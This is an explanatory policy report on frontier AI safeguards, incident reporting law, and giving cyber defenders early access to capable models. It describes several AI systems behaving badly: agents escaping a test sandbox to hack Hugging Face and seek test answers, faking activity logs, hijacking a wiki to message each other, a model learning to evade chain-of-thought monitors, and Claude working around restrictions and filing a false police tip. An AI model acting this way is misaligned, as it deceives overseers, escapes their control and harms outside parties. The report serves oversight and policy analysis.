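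The safeguards described so far mainly target people who misuse a model. A model that can hack can also do damage without a malicious user, if it breaks into a system as a shortcut to finishing its task. OpenAI tested for this after its agents compromised another company's systems during an evaluation. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Both models ran without the usual protections, so the difference reflects the models' own behaviour. But the tests were simulated, and OpenAI still monitors Astra's tool use in case it behaves differently elsewhere.

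Part of that monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this reasoning has become less reliable for monitoring. Astra can control what it writes better than Sol could, and it is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found that Astra behaved better overall, but its greater capability weakened a mitigation that had worked for Sol. Developers therefore need to test their safeguards again with each new model.

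None of these controls helps much if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Developers often rate their protection of the weights on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from level 1, security against amateurs, to level 5, security against the most capable states. Google DeepMind recommends a little more than level 2 for models that reach its critical levels of capability in hacking or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but says this would do little good unless the whole industry did the same. Most of the measures are also used to protect other kinds of sensitive data. Anthropic's 2024 plan required more than one person to approve access to the weights, and included fake weights to expose intruders.

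Companies also pay people to attack their safeguards. Anthropic rewards outsiders who find weaknesses, and it set a goal of building an automated system that could find at least as many serious weaknesses as all those participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with several months of results from rewarded attacks on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic did the comparison itself, but a system like this could make it much cheaper to repeat the tests for each model.

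### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of open weights

A developer of open-weight models gives up most of these safeguards and has to rely mainly on what it can build into the model. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Chinese developer Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

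So the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removal might work better against dangers that depend on specialised facts with few other uses, such as those needed for some steps in making a weapon. A test score is also only a rough guide to harm, and the missing 9.5 points could matter more than they appear to if they came from the hardest attacks.

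Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Until it published the weights, it could still have changed or withdrawn the model if users had discovered something alarming. After that, it could filter requests and check accounts only on its own service. Anyone running a copy elsewhere can train it further, possibly on the material that Moonshot removed. Removing data is still worthwhile because it is one of the few mitigations that also apply to copies run elsewhere. But the model, which scored 81%, still has a good deal of hacking ability that Moonshot's filters and account checks won't cover in those copies.

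### Releases that companies held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released that month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its instructions.

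NPR described this as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. In either case, OpenAI kept a more capable model from the public because of its own test results, as a pairing requirement would demand.

Four weeks before this decision, OpenAI had written that models with Astra's hacking ability needed safeguards against both malicious users and the models' own unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1, presumably at least as good at hacking, seems not to have met the second requirement. A company can add a filter to a finished model fairly quickly, but it may have to return a deceptive model to training.

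Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The decision would still have been OpenAI's if the results had been slightly better or a competitor had been about to launch, and one cautious decision is weak evidence of what it would do in those cases.

Anthropic went further in November by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies should slow down enough to build AI safely, though he opposes stopping development altogether. Anthropic's framework allows it to pause whenever it thinks fit, and the company can lift a voluntary pause just as freely.

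### How good are the frameworks?

Frameworks have also done poorly when outsiders compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The median score for risk treatment, which covers the mitigations themselves, was 21%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Each of those practices already appears in at least one published framework, so it would be hard to argue that such commitments are impossible. The gap was even larger for governance, where the median was 20% and the best-practice score was 75%. For risk analysis, the median was 17% and the best-practice score was only 28%, perhaps because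 no company yet knows how to do this well. Requiring companies to copy one another would therefore improve governance much more than risk analysis.

The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for better AI risk management, and they based their criteria on an earlier proposal by some of the same people. They scored what companies had promised, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also since revised their frameworks. The main complaint is that companies keep room for discretion with phrases such as "as appropriate", and promise to develop mitigations without specifying them. Readers can easily check whether this still applies to the new versions.

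Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier. This is a fair argument against naming a particular filter two years ahead, but a much weaker one against setting the result the filter has to achieve. A company could commit to a maximum share of harmful requests that get through, which the fentanyl programme did not have, and still leave its engineers free to choose the controls.

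Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Anthropic did give reasons when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In a public list of changes, Anthropic said it thought the main danger was large numbers of people getting unfiltered help with weapons, and that this was more likely to come from a failure of the filters than from a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is plausible, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic lowered the standard just before it first had to meet it. A company that wants outsiders to trust its thresholds would do better to change them when no release depends on the result.

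### Results before and after mitigation

A model's score with safeguards on can mislead if a company publishes it alone. A model that gives almost no useful help with a biological weapon may lack the knowledge, and a thief would then gain little from stealing it. But if it has the knowledge and strong safeguards block its use, theft would be a disaster. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing the model with its safeguards off.

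The results with and without safeguards also need to come from the same test. OpenAI published a good deal about Astra before its release, but its figures for the model's skill at exploiting known flaws came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, not the one most customers would use. The 91.5% refusal rate came from a different set of tasks. These results show that Astra is very capable and usually refuses, but not how much dangerous help remains available. Moonshot published less, but its two scores come from one test, so readers can see that removing the data made only a modest difference.

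Some details should stay private, since a precise account of which requests get through would help attackers. A total for each category of harm would reveal much less. Old tests can also lose their value. Astra scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 newer flaws. Companies that want comparable figures across models will have to keep replacing their tests and run the older model on the new tests too, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

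## How are harms from AI models detected and reported after release?

Once a model is in use, developers and governments have three sources of evidence about harm: the developer's own logs, reports from users and other outsiders, and incident reports that the law requires developers to send to a government. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required such incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

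### What developers and outsiders can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record each request, answer and action and link them to an account. These logs are the best evidence of misuse by people who would not report themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

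OpenAI can see in its logs what such operators made, but it needs outside evidence to judge the effect. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough that officials denied them, while the Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. OpenAI could describe only the campaigns it had found, and outsiders cannot tell how many it missed. An operator who loses an account can also switch to an open-weight model, and OpenAI cannot tell from its logs whether the campaign has moved or ended.

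People outside AI companies can see a harm but often can't tell which model caused it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both 2026).

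On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A false tip does little damage if it ends up in a spam folder, but one that sent detectives after an innocent person could have done a great deal in two months.

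### What developers must report

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show how they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires reports of "critical safety incidents", a much narrower category than the EU's "serious incidents".

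| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, but only if the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 15 days, but only if the harm is catastrophic or if access to a model's weights leads to death or injury |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from loss of control, access to the weights or a catastrophe |
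| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, for injuries with the same causes as above or catastrophic damage |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Not a separate category | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
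| Follow-up | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Optional |

"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped make. If a qualifying incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

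California gives AI developers the same reporting deadline as drug companies but sets a far higher threshold for when they must report. The European code is closer to the drug rule, which doesn't require proof of cause. Under the code, a developer must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was responsible.

In both places, however, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, which under the code means learning that its model was involved. A company that rarely checks its logs can therefore take months to report an incident and still meet the deadline. To limit this delay, the code has developers look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research, and tell users where to report problems.

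### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out of that environment and looked for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to 11–13 July.

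Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that safeguards on American models kept Hugging Face from using those models to trace the attack, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

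OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. According to OpenAI (2026), it also told the owners of other services where its models had used people's exposed passwords or keys. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement. Neither the European code nor SB 53 requires a developer to tell the victim or the public.

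OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, also briefed the European Commission before going public, Commission officials said on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July, so a company following the code would have had until 25 July to report it. OpenAI met that deadline if an informal briefing counts as a report. The Commission could not have punished a late report, because its power to enforce these rules began only on 2 August.

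It is less certain whether the AI Act required a report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The code applies to a model's whole life, including its development, but it is not law. The Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but does not mention cyberattacks.

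An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the category for deception could have covered the breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that this category's exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly and concludes that it did apply.

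When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but it came out after the state had given its answer. A report would have been due only if the breach also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

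More broadly, they object that the test is circular. A developer often cannot know whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, until someone investigates, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

### What counts as an incident

EU law is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The public learned of this months later from Reuters. OpenAI has since filed an incident report, but the European Commission would not disclose when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI about another case, the RubyGems incident, but had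 received no formal report.

The Commission has drafted guidance on what "serious incident" means, but the law firm Freshfields points out that it covers only high-risk AI systems, which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models. *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that the draft assumes one system and one failure. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents shared information and built on one another's work, so there may have been no single failure to report.

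The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly fall outside both sets of rules, because it injured nobody and Claude misled the police rather than Anthropic. SB 53 may not even apply to Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's main model lines, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

With a lower threshold for reporting, an office could receive thousands of trivial reports and easily miss a serious one. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every AI company's cybersecurity incidents reportable. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring very little information about most incidents, letting companies combine them in periodic reports, and requiring detailed reports only for the worst. That seems workable, since SB 53 already requires little more than a date, a short description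 and the reason the incident qualifies.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute because a company that admits to an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, but that other developers may have had them too. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

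### Harms per use

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether models were becoming safer without data on how much people use them. If a developer reports 20 incidents one year and 40 the next, but use of its models quadruples, the rate of incidents has halved. Drug regulators can calculate rates from insurers' records, but nothing similar exists for AI. Developers know how many requests they handle, but neither the European code nor SB 53 requires them to include that number in an incident report.

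The number of requests may not be the right denominator for agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend in pursuit of a few test questions. Hours of unsupervised work, or tasks with internet access, would probably measure exposure better. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board that OpenAI's agents had improvised and that 700 joined the attack. To calculate a rate, one would also need to know how many agents took the same tests but neither found the board nor joined the attack.

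The developer of an open-weight model cannot count its uses, because copies on other people's machines send no record back. Download figures help little, since a single copy might serve a million people or never run. Harms are just as hard to count, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face learned which model was used against it only because OpenAI found the attack in its own systems. If a criminal had run a downloaded model, no developer would have had logs to search.

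### Who can check, and who has to act

Outsiders need a developer's records to verify its account, and so far developers have mostly set the terms of access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. They could therefore learn a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

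The EU AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand information and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It has already sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover. But the enforcement unit had only 36 people when its powers took effect, The Next Web reported, and by 1 September the Commission had already sent requests to dozens of companies.

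Californians will learn much less, because incident reports there are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. In August the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but it can hardly do that if the main incidents of its first year are never recorded.

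Developers also have to act on what they detect, and OpenAI did not do enough before the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity, which staff traced to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It closed the routes they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet another way. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them to this test.

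The reporting rules would not have forced OpenAI to stop at any of those points. Under the European code, a developer must describe what it has done about an incident, and the incident counts as resolved only after the developer has taken corrective measures. But the reporting rules set no deadline for those measures, so a developer could keep sending updates every four weeks indefinitely. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents and to follow what they publish. A company that has promised only to review an incident complies by reviewing it, even if it changes nothing afterwards.

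## Can defenders be prepared before a dangerous capability becomes widely available?

Monitoring and incident reports help only with models whose developers keep watching them. An attacker who cannot get past one company's safeguards can look for an equally capable model with weaker ones. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become easier because the cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time their paper appeared, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did.

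The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability. Training the best model stays expensive, so a regulator has only a few companies to watch. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to achieve every year. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could guard enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

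### The adaptation buffer

Toner concludes that society should plan for a dangerous capability to spread and use the time before it does. This time, called the adaptation buffer, runs from the capability's first demonstration to its wide availability. Developers can make the buffer end later by keeping a model private or delaying open weights. They can also make it start earlier by forecasting the capability sooner, which gives defenders more time without delaying a release. For example, OpenAI publicly warned about Astra 27 days before the launch. If the company could have given the same warning in May, defenders would have had three months.

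The buffer can also end without warning if someone discovers a technique that makes models already available much better at hacking. Toner doesn't claim that the strategy will always work, and limits it to misuse by people. The strategy offers much less protection against a model that escapes human control, which could happen inside the company that built it before anyone else has a copy.

How defenders should use the time before a capability spreads depends on where they can interrupt the harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe three types of adaptation, which would all apply if a terrorist group used AI to attack a water system. Avoidance makes the attempt less attractive, through better intrusion detection and agreements between countries to prosecute attackers. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, through AI tools for defenders and warnings shared between utilities. Remedy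 limits the damage if the attack does succeed, through spare equipment, repair plans and compensation. An AI developer can supply some of the tools, but the rest is up to utilities and governments.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic tried to give defenders time to prepare with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

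Mythos Preview found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. One of those partners, the internet services company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

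Outsiders cannot check how many of these flaws the partners fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that flaws Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software never appear in Anthropic's public figures. There are some signs of progress, such as a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with over five times as many patches as usual.

Anthropic's public figures for open-source software show reports of flaws arriving much faster than patches. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported another 3,491 flaws and learned of another 532 patches. The number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled, to 4,458.

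Many other flaws had not even reached the maintainers who could fix them. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers, according to Anthropic, which blames limited capacity. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without outside review, which saves it time but creates work for maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

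A patch protects users only once they install it. In open-source software, attackers can often read the patch in the public code and work out the flaw before most users have the update. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 Firefox patches and found that they took a median of 19 days to reach a release. Businesses typically take weeks or months to fix flaws, partly because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

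Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer maintainer to accept each repair. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

VulnCheck, a security company, calls Glasswing's results a "staggering failure", citing 217 fixes from 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh, because most of those findings had never reached a maintainer, and the 217 are only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while its dashboard lists 629 patches. VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*,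 the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but Anthropic could let independent auditors see them.

More worryingly, VulnCheck also reports that the number of findings the ledger marks as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some of the increase may come from the timing of updates. But if other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait for review, attackers can find them too.

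### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor lasted about three weeks. On 30 April, 23 days after Glasswing began, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. It passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

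This left some of the buffer in place. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own servers and first offered a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders. Anthropic followed on 9 June with Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted.

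Open-weight models pose a harder problem, because users can remove the safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, and found that its safeguards let it help users develop attacks. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company used the delay to test and strengthen the model's own controls. The delay gave defenders about as much time as it takes, on average, to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

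Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models differ. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025 and found a narrower gap in July 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 at the level of the best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks GLM-5.3 has already reached Mythos Preview's level. If Lambert is right, defenders had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and an open-weight equivalent. On Barry's estimate, an equivalent would not arrive until October or November.

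Part of the disagreement arises because tests measure different skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. On a test of attacking hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Open-weight models may therefore have caught up at finding flaws but still be well behind at turning them into working attacks.

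### What happened next

In October, a run of critical flaws in common software became known as "Black October". Details of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, leaked before the fixes were ready, according to *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026). GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code, fixed a maximum-severity flaw that affected versions going back 12 years, according to *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (The Hacker News, 2026). Attackers had exploited another GitLab flaw in September, a day after its disclosure, according to *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026).

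None of this proves that attackers were using GLM-5.3, since defenders with better tools also find and announce more flaws. Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. By 30 October, Lambert was less comfortable with the word "fine" but still saw existing problems accelerating and emergency teams under strain, rather than a disaster. One reason is that exploiting a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

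Defenders also create new work for themselves as they adopt AI. In November, researchers at Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an Anthropic standard that lets AI assistants use other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that many still had no fix.

### Biology needs a longer head start

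A few months is enough to repair a lot of software, but most biological defences take longer. A programmer can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines. A vaccine has to be tested in human trials, manufactured, and given to each person. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. Early access to a model might help researchers design a vaccine, but it would do much less to speed up the trials.

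Toner's list of biological defences includes screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Screening is probably the quickest to expand, because DNA manufacturers can check orders before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker would choose. A universal flu vaccine is still a research problem.

For biology, a buffer that starts on the day a company finishes its model may be too short to help much. Governments would have to start preparing when tests first suggest that the capability is coming. When OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known pathogens, Toner thought this point had already arrived for those pathogens.

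### Who gets early access?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that staged access gives selected companies an advantage and leaves small defenders exposed. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to 200, but it favoured large, well-known companies, and OpenAI's first group of vetted defenders overlapped heavily with it. A small bank or hospital outside both groups has to wait for access while attackers use whatever they can get. R Street also fears that AI companies will spend money on lawyers and lobbying to win official favour instead of improving their products.

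Its argument rests partly on how good open-weight models already were. The security startup Aisle gave eight of them the code containing a famous flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it, including a very small and cheap one. But detecting a flaw is much easier when a model is given the relevant code than when it has to search a whole operating system, so the test provides little evidence of how many flaws those models would have found by themselves.

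R Street also argues that equal access favours defenders. If a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank can scan its own source code and close a flaw permanently, while the attacker can only exploit it. This argument works well for code that the bank wrote and can fix quickly, but banks also run a lot of software from other companies and must wait for those companies to fix it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker may need hours to exploit a flaw that takes weeks to patch. Willison (2026) supported the restriction for this reason in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

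Small organisations can benefit from a programme without joining it. A clinic that runs Windows is safer if Microsoft finds a flaw before attackers do, provided the clinic installs the update. The clinic doesn't get this protection for old or specialised software that no partner maintains.

In *Beyond Glasswing* (Lawfare, 2026), Ee and Kraprayoon accept much of R Street's complaint but want more active help for defenders rather than an open release. They proposed a scheme much like Glasswing in 2025, and now warn that its head start will be wasted unless someone turns model access into usable protection. They compare this with China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and the Chinese vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed.

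Under one proposal, governments would first decide whom to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and software that many sectors depend on. Developers and security companies would then turn general models into tools that a water utility can run safely, and test them on digital copies of its control systems. Finally, engineers would work inside organisations that cannot afford their own experts. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch software flaws in hospitals.

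The case for restricting access also weakens as other models catch up. Once anyone can download a model that finds flaws as well as the restricted one, the restriction denies small defenders a tool that attackers already have. Safeguards on American models already forced Hugging Face to fall back on GLM-5.2 in July. Developers could therefore release flaw-finding and patching before help with building attacks, where open-weight models appear to be further behind. Anthropic took a step in this direction in October, when it merged Glasswing into its three access tiers for security professionals. But access alone won't clear the backlog. Experts told Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that repair was still the bottleneck.

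### What a developer can do, and what it cannot

A rule could reasonably require a developer to warn the government and the most exposed defenders as soon as tests suggest a dangerous capability, and to give defenders access before the public. The developer should publish how it chooses these defenders, and include companies that provide security for many small organisations. It should report the software flaws it discovers at a pace maintainers can manage, with evidence that each flaw is real and, where possible, a proposed patch. It should also pay for the work these discoveries create. For an open-weight model, all of this has to happen before the weights are public.

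The restriction should have a review date, and reviewers should check whether comparable models are already available. Outsiders would also need regular figures on how many flaws the developer has reported and how many have been fixed, including totals from partners that currently publish nothing.

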